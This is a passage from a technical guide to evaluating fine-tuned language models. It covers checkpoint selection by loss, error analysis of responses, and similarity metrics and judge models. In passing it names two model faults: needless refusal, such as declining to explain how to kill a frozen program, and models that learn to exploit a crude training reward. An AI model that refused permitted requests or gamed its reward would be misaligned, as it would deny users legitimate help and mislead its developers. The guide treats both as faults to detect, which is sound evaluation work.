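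In a further test with 1,024 validation questions for GSM8K, choosing the checkpoint by loss was only 0.10 points worse than keeping the last one. The interval ran from −0.97 to +1.36, so choosing by loss could be either worse or better. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on small mathematics datasets, and the size of the difference between the two methods may not be the same for a general assistant.

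#### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Choosing a checkpoint by its generated answers can also mislead, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are all truly 70% accurate, and a developer tests each on 300 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint would score about 4 points above its true accuracy. The effect is smaller in practice because checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, but it does not disappear.

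Chang and colleagues measured how much of a checkpoint's apparent improvement comes from choosing and testing it on the same questions, an effect they call same-item optimism. They split their test questions into two halves, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, with an interval that included zero. These figures are averages over 200 splits for each run. Almost all of the apparent improvement was therefore same-item optimism.

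The selected checkpoint therefore still needs scoring on the test set, whether a program, a judge model or people produced the scores used to select it.

Keeping the last checkpoint avoids this problem, but only because someone has already decided when to stop training. Chang and colleagues' main runs lasted between 249 and 756 parameter updates. If a run goes on far too long, its last checkpoint may be poor, as O'Neill and colleagues' IFEval results after eight epochs suggest.

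The best checkpoint may also depend on what the developer plans to do next. Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce answers that earn a higher reward. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, warn that high scores after supervised fine-tuning can be misleading about results after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans both stages needs to test the final model rather than rely on scores from the first stage.

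### Comparing base models and datasets

Loss predicts answer quality less well when the candidates start from different base models. O'Neill and colleagues compared nine base models on their four tasks before any fine-tuning: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Within each family, models with lower loss scored higher on every task. Across both families, the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but scored lower.

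This result is less firm than the one from the 224 fine-tuned models. It comes from only nine models, none of which had yet learned the tasks. Within a family, larger models tended to have lower losses and higher scores, so size may account for much of the agreement. The two families also use different tokenizers, which affects the loss per token. An average answer in the support data is 167 tokens long with Qwen3's tokenizer and 129 with Llama's. Still, a developer who compares candidates from two families faces the same complications and can't separate them using the loss.

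In a much larger experiment, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and 10 datasets. They concluded that the perplexity of the training data under the base model, before any fine-tuning, consistently predicts how well fine-tuning works. For many models and tests, datasets with lower perplexity led to greater improvements. This result does not show that a fine-tuned model's own perplexity predicts the quality of its answers.

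That finding can help a developer decide which dataset to try first. It does not show that a fine-tuned model with lower validation perplexity gives better answers, because Harada and colleagues did not use validation perplexity in this comparison. It also does not show that low perplexity causes the improvement, because datasets differ in many ways. For example, the FLAN collection of traditional language tasks made models worse on most tests, whereas Alpaca's instructions generally helped.

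#### A small replication with GPT-2

Thomas, the software engineer who worked through Raschka's book, met a similar puzzle in experiments small enough for one person to run. He trained several models about the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on web text, then fine-tuned them and OpenAI's original GPT-2 models on the Alpaca dataset until the validation loss began to rise. A judge model scored their answers out of 100. Thomas's *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* lists 16 models, five of which appear here.

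| Base model | Loss on web text before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | 3.231 | 41.62 |
| Thomas's model with the lowest loss | 3.419 | 19.25 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 26.73 |
| Thomas's model with the lowest score | 3.578 | 10.29 |
| A model that Thomas trained on educational web pages | 4.167 | 18.68 |

The table lists the base models' losses on web text, not validation losses from fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning loss predicts answer quality. It instead tests the assumption that the base model that best predicts ordinary text will also make the best assistant.

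Loss predicted answer quality poorly. OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored higher than every model that Thomas had trained, including three with a lower loss. It has about 124 million parameters, compared with 163 million for his models, and the loss test used the same kind of web text that most of his models had learned from. The model trained on educational pages had the highest loss of all 16 but ranked fifth for answer quality. Across all 16, the Spearman correlation between loss and score is −0.23. It is −0.17 among the 12 models that Thomas trained on the same general web text, although neither figure is precise with so few models.

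Thomas suspects that two base models can predict web text equally well and still differ in how easily fine-tuning can turn them into assistants. He has not established the cause, but he considered the quality of OpenAI's training data and the possibility that OpenAI trained on much more of it.

Thomas had also found large differences between models that should have been almost identical. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* describes two pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on his own computer and the other in the cloud. The models in a pair had the same design and training plan, but the hardware divided the work differently. Thomas fine-tuned all four several times and had a judge model score the answers of all his models together, so that it applied the same standard to each.

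| | Improved plan, own computer | Improved plan, cloud | Basic plan, own computer | Basic plan, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 3.538 | 3.578 | 3.684 | 3.692 |
| Score, stopping when validation loss rose | 18.65 | 11.91 | 13.36 | 17.10 |
| Score, same rule, repeated | 16.97 | 10.40 | 13.61 | 13.57 |
| Score after four epochs | 14.46 | 10.07 | 10.65 | 12.55 |
| Score after seven epochs | 16.91 | 10.59 | 13.68 | 14.82 |

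With the improved plan, the model from Thomas's own computer won every time, by 4 to 7 points, even though the models' losses differed by only 0.04.

Judging the same answers repeatedly changed these four models' scores by at most 1.5 points, so inconsistent judging does not explain the gap.

With the basic plan, the cloud model's lead of almost 4 points disappeared when Thomas repeated the fine-tuning under the same rule. Some of the differences between his models therefore come from chance in the fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes each candidate only once may mistake a lucky run for a better base model. Thomas did not record the validation losses from fine-tuning, so his results don't show whether the weaker models could have been identified from those losses.

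### When the loss can guide a choice

The results conflict less than they first seem to, because the researchers used the loss for different choices.

| Evidence | What stayed the same | What varied | Did lower loss go with better answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, 224 models | Base model, data, method and one epoch of training | Learning rate and batch size | Usually, but not among runs with similar losses |
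| O'Neill and colleagues, one to eight epochs | Base model, data and method | Length of training | No: task scores held up as the loss rose |
| InstructGPT and LIMA | Base model and data | Length of training | No: answers improved as the loss rose |
| Chang and colleagues | A single training run | Checkpoint | Not reliably: the last checkpoint was usually a better choice |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | A single training run | Checkpoint | No: later checkpoints did better |
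| O'Neill and colleagues, nine base models | Test examples | Base model | Within a family, but only weakly across families |
| Thomas | Fine-tuning data | Base model | Only weakly, using loss on web text |

Loss predicted answer quality best when all the candidates had trained on the same data for the same time. Then, a high loss often comes from a learning rate that was too low for the model to learn the task or so high that training became unstable, and either problem is likely to make the answers worse too. When candidates trained for different lengths of time, a higher loss may instead come from the model becoming more confident, which can leave the answers it chooses unchanged. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly.

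A developer can therefore use validation loss to narrow down the settings within a recipe, then compare generated answers from the few remaining runs. To decide when to stop training, it is reasonable to include the checkpoint with the lowest loss in the comparison, along with later checkpoints, including the last. If the candidates have different base models or tokenizers, the developer should compare their answers from the start. In every case, the developer also needs to test separately whether the model has kept its other abilities.

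Even a perfect ranking of candidate models would not settle whether to release one, because the best of ten may still be bad. Raschka's GPT-2 had its lowest reported validation loss at the end of training but still named the wrong type of cloud in one of its answers.

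## Reading the model's responses

Raschka read his model's answer and learned that it confuses two kinds of cloud, which no loss figure could have shown him. Many developers start by typing in a few favourite questions and reading the responses. Some also base decisions on this reading, as the LIMA team did when it chose its checkpoints by hand. The evidence is much stronger if the developer saves the responses, writes down the faults and counts them, because a colleague can then check the work.

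### Preparing the responses

The developer first chooses the prompts and uses the same template and decoding settings as the product. If the product uses sampling, the developer needs several responses to each prompt.

A program saves the model's answers to every prompt before anyone reads them, so nobody can quietly rerun a prompt that got a bad answer. Raschka's code for the Manning textbook generates all 110 test responses in 80 seconds and stores each one in a file with its instruction, input and reference answer.

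Keeping the raw output also helps. Raschka's code deletes the template's response heading wherever it occurs, which makes the file easier to read but would also hide any headings the model printed in the middle of its answers. The code cuts each response off at 256 tokens, so a response of exactly that length might otherwise never have ended.

The reader should see each response beside its instruction, its reference answer and the base model's answer. The reference answer makes factual errors easier to spot, and the base model's answer shows what fine-tuning changed. If both models give the same false date, the error probably comes from the base model, but if only the fine-tuned model gives it, the fine-tuning data are worth checking.

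Reading responses also tempts developers to fix the faults they find, for example by adding training examples. Since the test set must not guide such changes, it is safer to explore using responses to validation prompts, and to read the test responses only when the developer no longer intends to change the model.

### Notes, groups and counts

Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a procedure for reading responses in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. A person who knows the subject reads the responses and writes a free-form note on anything wrong. "Names the wrong cloud" is a more useful note than "bad answer". If a long exchange contains several faults, Husain and Shankar suggest noting the first, because early mistakes often cause later ones. The reader then sorts the notes into named groups and counts the notes in each group.

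Husain and Shankar consider sorting the notes the most important step. Notes such as "names the wrong cloud" and "gives the wrong year for a treaty" belong together as factual errors. "Writes a sentence where the user wanted a name" belongs in a different group because it needs a different fix. A few training examples can teach the model to give shorter answers, but they won't supply missing knowledge.

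The reader stops when new responses neither reveal new faults nor change the existing groups. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends reading at least about 100 varied records, the first 30 without a model's help. A model that suggests problems too early can bias the reader, who may then miss faults that only someone who knows the product would recognize. After those 30, a model can search the rest for similar cases, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion.

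The method comes from qualitative social research. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed building theories from data instead of starting with a hypothesis. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu et al., 2026) describes the method's usual stages. Open coding attaches short labels to incidents in each document. Axial coding links those labels across documents and groups them into categories, and theoretical coding joins the categories into one account. Developers who only want a list of faults can skip the last stage.

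Glaser and Strauss also supplied the stopping rule, which they called theoretical saturation. In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) review several later attempts to work out how soon saturation occurs. In one study of 60 interviews, 70% of the 114 themes had appeared after six interviews and 92% after twelve. Guest and colleagues propose dividing the number of new themes in the latest two or three interviews by the number found in the first four to six, and stopping when the result is at most 5%, or zero for a stricter test. They warn that meeting the threshold does not guarantee saturation.

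Sample sizes that suffice for interview studies are too small for model responses, because a long interview touches on many themes, while one of Raschka's responses is typically a sentence with one fault or none. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule of analysing perhaps ten interviews and stopping once three more add nothing new. A reader who stopped after 13 model responses would have a 77% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of responses.

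### Faults that reading catches

Some faults are obvious. Raschka's base model repeated the instruction instead of following it. A model can also get stuck in a loop, as one did in Macocco and colleagues' experiments when it kept repeating a sentence about a carrot. Template text can leak into an answer, for example when a heading that introduces the response appears halfway through it.

A response can run past the end of the answer for at least two reasons. Either the sampling code doesn't stop at the end-of-text token, or the model never produces that token. Raschka's training program, which prints a sample after each epoch, shows the first problem. In both samples, the model wrote a correct passive sentence and the end-of-text token, then started a new copy of the prompt template. In the second, it also generated a question about the capital of the United Kingdom. A model that never produces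 the token needs different training, and the reader can tell the two cases apart only in the raw output.

Fluent false statements take more effort to catch. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) print an answer comparing two reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and actor-critic. The answer has an introduction, four neat bullet points and a summary, but they judge it completely inaccurate. According to one bullet point, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. A reader who did not know the subject would find nothing odd about the answer.

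Other answers are correct but tedious to read. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters that was asked to find the difference between 2(6) + 4(3) and 8(3 + 3). It put each step under a heading, explained the order of operations and described in words how to multiply 2 by 6. The opposite fault is needless refusal, as when a model will not explain how to kill a frozen program because the request contains the word "kill".

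Sometimes the test set is at fault. A reference answer may be wrong or out of date, or an instruction may have more than one reasonable meaning. In an experiment in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), the prompt told a model to list the well-known names in a tweet but not to "extract hashtags as entities". For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. A score on that item is of little use until someone settles what the instruction means, and an automatic scorer would not reveal the ambiguity.

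### How much a small sample can miss

If a fault occurs in a share p of all responses, the probability of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen responses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs in 2% of responses, a reader who looks at 50 responses has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of missing it altogether.

By the same formula, a reader would still see no case in 50 responses 5% of the time if the true rate were 5.8%. Seeing none therefore leaves rates of up to nearly 6% plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of responses approximates this limit well.

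| Responses read | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.5% | Highest plausible rate if the reader sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% | 5.8% |
| 110 | 89% | 42% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 78% | 1.0% |

Someone who read all 110 of Raschka's test responses would probably miss a fault that affects one response in 200. In a product that answers 100,000 requests a day, that fault would occur about 500 times a day.

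One sighting may not be enough either, because a reader can easily dismiss a single odd answer as an accident. A fault that occurs in 2% of responses has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in 50. If a model had ten unrelated faults, each in 2% of its responses, someone who read 50 would miss three or four of them on average. Counts are also rough, since three padded answers in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

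All these figures depend on the reader recognising every fault on sight and drawing the responses at random. The first 50 responses in a file are a poor choice if the file groups similar tasks together.

### How readers are misled

Gudibande and colleagues showed that the second assumption can fail badly. In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT. The researchers trained their own imitations, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on conversations people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

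Tests of particular abilities gave very different results. On Natural Questions, which asks for short facts, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and so penalises a model that has learned to answer in conversational sentences. But the imitation models also failed to improve on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where that explanation is less plausible.

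The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers', so adding a model as a second reader would not have exposed the problem.

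The crowd workers had no reference answers and generally no expert knowledge. A developer who reads each response beside a reference answer, when one exists, is more likely to notice errors. These models are very weak by current standards, but readers without references or expertise probably still miss errors, since newer models write even more convincingly when they are wrong.

A reader's standards can also change as they read more responses. Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals, all experienced in building products on language models, mark a model's answers to the tweet task as good or bad. Each had up to 40 minutes, and a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this criteria drift. One participant,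 who had chosen criteria before grading anything, said afterwards that "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

Some of this drift is learning, which is a good reason to read responses before writing a rubric, but some of it looks more worrying. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. The first rule may have been too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model. The study did not test which criteria were better, and nine people in one short session cannot show how common either kind of change is. Still, it makes sense to write down the release requirements before reading any responses, and to reread the early responses once the list of faults has settled. A second pass can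 also correct grading errors, such as those of one participant who twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The choice of prompts can also change the verdict. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. In a survey of 51 people, 82% said they did this, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all the respondents were technical users recruited through social media, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public.

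The researchers then imitated the practice with 100 short programming problems. They described four kinds of user, had a model rewrite the problems as each user might phrase them, and asked judge models which of two answers would suit that user better. A correct answer always beat an incorrect one. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original wording, 6% with a neutral rewording, and 77% with the beginner's wording. GPT-5.1 tended to answer briefly by default, while the smaller model explained more.

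Human graders largely agreed with the judge models on the original prompts, but the human check on the rewritten prompts was small and inconclusive, so it is uncertain how much the rewriting changed the results. A developer whose test instructions are all terse textbook exercises should still read some of the model's answers to requests in users' own words.

### From impressions to measurements

VibeCheck, a system by Dunlap and colleagues, tests impressions such as "the new model is friendlier" by comparing two models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o first reads a small sample of answer pairs and proposes ways the two models' answers differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two judge models then decide which answer is friendlier in each pair of a larger set. They judge every pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and a verdict that changes with the order counts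 as a tie.

Each pair of responses scores 1, 0 or −1, and the average shows how consistently the models differ. If the new model is friendlier on 60 prompts out of 100, the old one is friendlier on 20, and the other 20 are ties, the average is 0.4. VibeCheck discards a difference if the average is too close to zero or if the two judges agree little more often than they would by chance.

Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to compare Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations in which users had picked the better answer. The differences it found identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted the users' choice only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A list of ten common differences that GPT-4o had written in advance predicted the choices about equally well. The method is therefore better at confirming that two models differ than at showing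 which difference matters to users.

VibeCheck can also miss serious problems. On an older collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT, it found most of the differences that 200 human readers had reported, but missed some, including that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o failed to detect this because it has the same weakness. A developer could use VibeCheck to find out whether fine-tuning has made a model wordier, but cannot rely on it to detect that the model has become less truthful.

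More recent tools automate both the note-taking and the grouping, mainly for agents, whose transcripts can be too long for people to read many of them. In Lu and colleagues' system, one model labels the incidents in each transcript and quotes the evidence, while other models group the labels and merge the groups into a running list. The system stops when two rounds in a row add almost no new categories. On three collections of transcripts in which experts had already classified the failures, it found between 74% and 91% of the experts' failure types. It also found some that the experts had no category for, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

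Those results are good enough to be useful, but up to a quarter of the known types went undiscovered. A judge model also decided what counted as a match. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives an example of how grouping can go wrong. Users keep complaining about "lag", a model files the complaints under general performance issues, and the developer never learns that slow replies are a recurring problem.

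Some tools make such mistakes easier to find. Transluce's *Docent Agent* produces reports that cite every run behind each claim. *Insights Generator* (2026) instructs its model to support each finding with at least eight verbatim quotations and not to generalise from fewer than 20 transcripts in a comparison. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a model suggested labels and the six researchers decided whether to accept them. They then tested for saturation by checking whether material they had set aside produced any new labels. Anyone reading chatbot responses could similarly set 50 aside, then check them for new faults once the list of faults seems complete.

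### Why read first, and why not stop there

Every automatic score measures something chosen in advance, and developers don't know what to choose until they have read some responses. A similarity score or a judge model may rate some answers lower without showing that the sampling code ignores the end token. Reading 100 short responses at a minute each takes less than two hours, and a fault that spoils one answer in ten will almost certainly appear among them.

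Reading responses gives much stronger grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. A handful of leaked headings is enough to hold a model back, but 100 clean answers do little to rule out rare faults or errors in claims that the reader could not check. The reader is also often the person who trained the model, and may be inclined to overlook its faults.

Once developers have named a fault, they can look for it in far more responses than anyone could read. Code can find leaked headings, loops and answers that hit the token limit. Identifying padding and needless refusals takes judgement, so developers may need a judge model to count them. Husain and Shankar recommend having an expert label 100 to 200 examples of each such fault to check that the judge recognises it.

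## Scoring responses by computed similarity to a reference

A developer comparing ten checkpoints on Raschka's 110 test instructions would have to read 1,100 responses. A program can instead score each response by its similarity to a reference answer. This takes little compute, and scoring the same response again gives the same result. Researchers developed the oldest similarity measures for translations, summaries and answers to short factual questions, and later applied them to instruction-following models.

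### Matching words

Exact match gives a response 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Programs usually normalise both texts first by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. Equivalent answers can still fail to match, and *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* gives the example of 1/2 and 0.5. *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, came with several people's answers to each test question. When the researchers scored one person's answers against the others', only 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches were trivial, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

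Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (Tokens here are usually whole words, not the pieces that a language model processes.) Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

where m is the number of shared words and a and b are the lengths of the two texts. If there are several references, the program keeps the highest score. Token F1 ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical.

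BLEU, a measure from machine translation, also counts sequences of two, three and four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here p₂, for example, is the share of the response's two-word sequences that also appear in a reference. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the response's. Without this penalty, a model could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. If any of the four shares is zero, the score is zero, so programs often replace zeros with small values.

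ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It then uses the F1 formula, with m as the length of that series.

### A wrong answer that outscores a right one

Raschka's cloud answer has 11 words and its reference has 10. They share the eight words "the type of cloud associated with thunderstorms is" in the same order. Precision is 8/11, recall is 8/10 and ROUGE-L is 0.76. The Austen answer has nine words, including both words of its reference, so precision is 2/9, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.36.

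| Model's answer | Quality | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... as fast as a bullet" | acceptable | 0 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| "... is a cumulus cloud" | wrong | 0 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| "... is Jane Austen" | correct | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |

The wrong answer scores higher than the correct Austen answer on every measure that gives partial credit. BLEU gives the Austen answer zero because a two-word reference contains no three-word sequences to match.

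One reason is that all words count equally. Only one of the 11 words in the cloud answer makes it wrong, and the rest is routine wording shared with the reference. The loss has the same weakness. The other reason is that one reference is a full sentence and the other is just a name. Answering the cloud question with just "Cumulonimbus" would have been right and scored 0.18, while copying "The car is very fast" without adding a simile would have scored 0.67.

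Using recall alone would rank these three answers better, because the Austen answer contains the whole reference. But a model could then get full marks by listing 20 novelists, including Jane Austen.

The same faults appear in larger collections. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, had people compare models' answers with SQuAD's references. The raters judged 55% of the pairs that did not match exactly to be equivalent. "Napoleon" scored zero against "Napoleon's", while "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", a different claim.

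### Comparing meanings

BERTScore gives credit for different words with similar meanings. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The program pairs every token in the response with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. Pairing in the other direction gives recall, and the two combine into F1 as before. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

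$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simpler method uses one vector, called a sentence embedding, for each whole text. In *SEMSCORE*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) proposed scoring a response by the cosine between its embedding and the reference's. They used an embedding model trained on a billion pairs of sentences. One of their examples shows why comparing embeddings might help. The reference was "Glad you made it safe and sound" and a model wrote "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues". A human rater gave the response the top grade, but its ROUGE-L score was only 0.143 because the sentences share a single word.

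An answer can be close in meaning to the reference and still be wrong. Two sentences that name different thunderstorm clouds are close in meaning, so either measure is likely to give Raschka's cloud answer a high score.

A high similarity score can also make a developer think a model is doing very well when answers to unrelated questions might score almost as high. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer 11,528 questions from the forum r/AskReddit. They compared the answers with people's replies, then shuffled the answers among the questions and scored them again. Average BERTScore F1 was 85.3–86.6% for the matched pairs and 84.3% for the shuffled ones.

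Cosine similarity separated the real pairs (about 29%) from the shuffled ones (about 5%) much better, but it didn't help choose a model because all five models' averages were within 0.6 points of each other. BERTScore's precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. The largest gap between models was 0.63 standard deviations before the researchers adjusted for length and 0.09 after.

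That result does not prove that the measures missed real differences, because the five may have been about equally good. Three judge models also found little difference between them, and the study had no human ratings to settle the question. The result does show that a developer should compare average lengths before trusting a difference in BERTScore.

### Short answers and long ones

How well these measures work depends heavily on the task. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) fine-tuned three base models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters on Alpaca's instructions, in English, Swedish or both. The models answered 300 test items from 20 tasks, and three people rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 3.

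The researchers then took pairs of answers and checked how often each measure agreed with the people about which was better or whether they were equally good. Computed scores are seldom identical, so small differences counted as ties (below 0.061 for ROUGE-L). They also tested GPT-4 as a judge model, with and without the reference answer. These are the shares of English pairs on which each method agreed with the people:

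| Method | Short-answer tasks | Long-answer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.69 | 0.50 |

For short answers, ROUGE-L was nearly as good as GPT-4 given the reference and clearly better than GPT-4 without it. Many of the short-answer tasks asked for one of a few fixed labels, so a correct answer usually matched the reference word for word.

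All four methods did badly on long answers, where the best figure was only 0.58. Across all the tasks, people rated the two answers equally in about 56% of pairs, so a program that always declared a tie would have agreed with them about that often. This comparison is rough because the share of ties varied between tasks. One task was to write a title for a text, and a single reference cannot cover all the good titles.

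ROUGE-L was also unreliable on some short answers. In one task the possible labels were "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any wrong label shares two of its three words with the right one, so a model that was always wrong could still average about 0.66. Agreement on short answers fell to 0.82 in Swedish, where models sometimes wrote a synonym instead of the required label.

### Ranking models by their averages

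A measure that often misjudges single answers may still rank models well, because some of its errors cancel out over many responses. Aynetdinov and Akbik tested this on 252 varied instructions with 12 models, from untuned base models to GPT-4. They ranked the models by average human grade and by average score on each measure.

Twelve models form 66 pairs. Cosine similarity put four of these pairs in the wrong order, BERTScore five and ROUGE-L seven. The researchers present cosine similarity as the best measure they tried, but it misordered only one fewer pair than BERTScore.

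The overall ranking was fairly easy to get right because the models differed so much in quality. The measures were less accurate among the strongest models. Human graders ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo second, but all three measures placed it below at least two older models. A developer choosing between good checkpoints faces this harder comparison.

#### The case for BLEU

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that measures such as ROUGE and BERTScore are often counterproductive because they reward resemblance to a reference rather than success for the user. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) present the best opposing evidence in *BLEUBERI*. They took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses and pick the better one, and left out ties. They had strong models write references and, for each request, predicted that the user would prefer the response with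 the higher BLEU score.

With five references, this prediction was right 74.2% of the time, although BLEU only matches words. Two reward models were right about 76–78% of the time, and always choosing the longer response was right 65.1% of the time.

The quality of the references made a large difference. With one reference, agreement was above 72% if Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote it, but 60.9% if a Qwen model with half a billion parameters did, which is worse than always choosing the longer response. Length also mattered, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses and agreement was only 69.5%. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways.

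These results conflict less with Doostmohammadi and colleagues' than they seem to. The long-answer tasks in that study often had a single sentence as the reference, whereas a detailed reference gives BLEU more facts and formatting to match. For example, when a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English, the better response got a higher BLEU score for including both language headings and the figure of 6.1 billion. Leaving out ties also made the test easier, and users' preferences are not the same as correctness.

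Chang, Kim and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. A judge model scored responses to four sets of instructions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with BLEU averaged 44.6, compared with 45.9 for the same model trained with a reward model. The BLEU result is surprisingly good, since training against a crude measure often teaches a model to exploit it. A developer who trains with BLEU needs a different measure for the final evaluation.

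At 74%, the method still misjudges about one pair in four. Averaging reduces random errors, but it does not remove a consistent bias toward responses of a certain length or in the style of the model that wrote the references. The style bias is serious if the same model also wrote the fine-tuning data, because the score would then reward the kind of imitation that misled Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers.

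### Small models trained to compare answers

Another approach is to train a model to decide whether a response and a reference give the same answer. The model can be small because checking an answer against a known one is usually easier than finding it. Bulian and colleagues used their human ratings to train BEM, a classifier built on the small language model BERT. It reads the question, the source passage and both answers, so it can learn that "secondary school" is an adequate reply when the question asks what kind of teachers are retiring. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) later compared BEM with a human expert on questions about images. They agreed in about 96% of cases, with BEM stricter in 3% and the expert stricter in 1%.

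Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, updated the idea and tested it on answers from 36 models to 15 sets of questions. They trained a matcher with 210 million parameters on about a million examples, each consisting of a question, a response and a reference. They compared it with the usual rules, under which a model has to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, which a program extracts. The program applies exact match to multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L to answers taken from a passage, and a mathematical checker to calculations.

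The table shows how often each method correctly marked a response as right or wrong, averaged over the question sets of each kind. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B are general models that the researchers prompted to judge responses with access to the reference.

| Kind of question | Rules | Trained matcher | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 89% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Answer taken from a passage | 73% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
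| Mathematics | 87% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

The matcher clearly beat the rules and was about as accurate as judges more than 50 times its size. It takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor.

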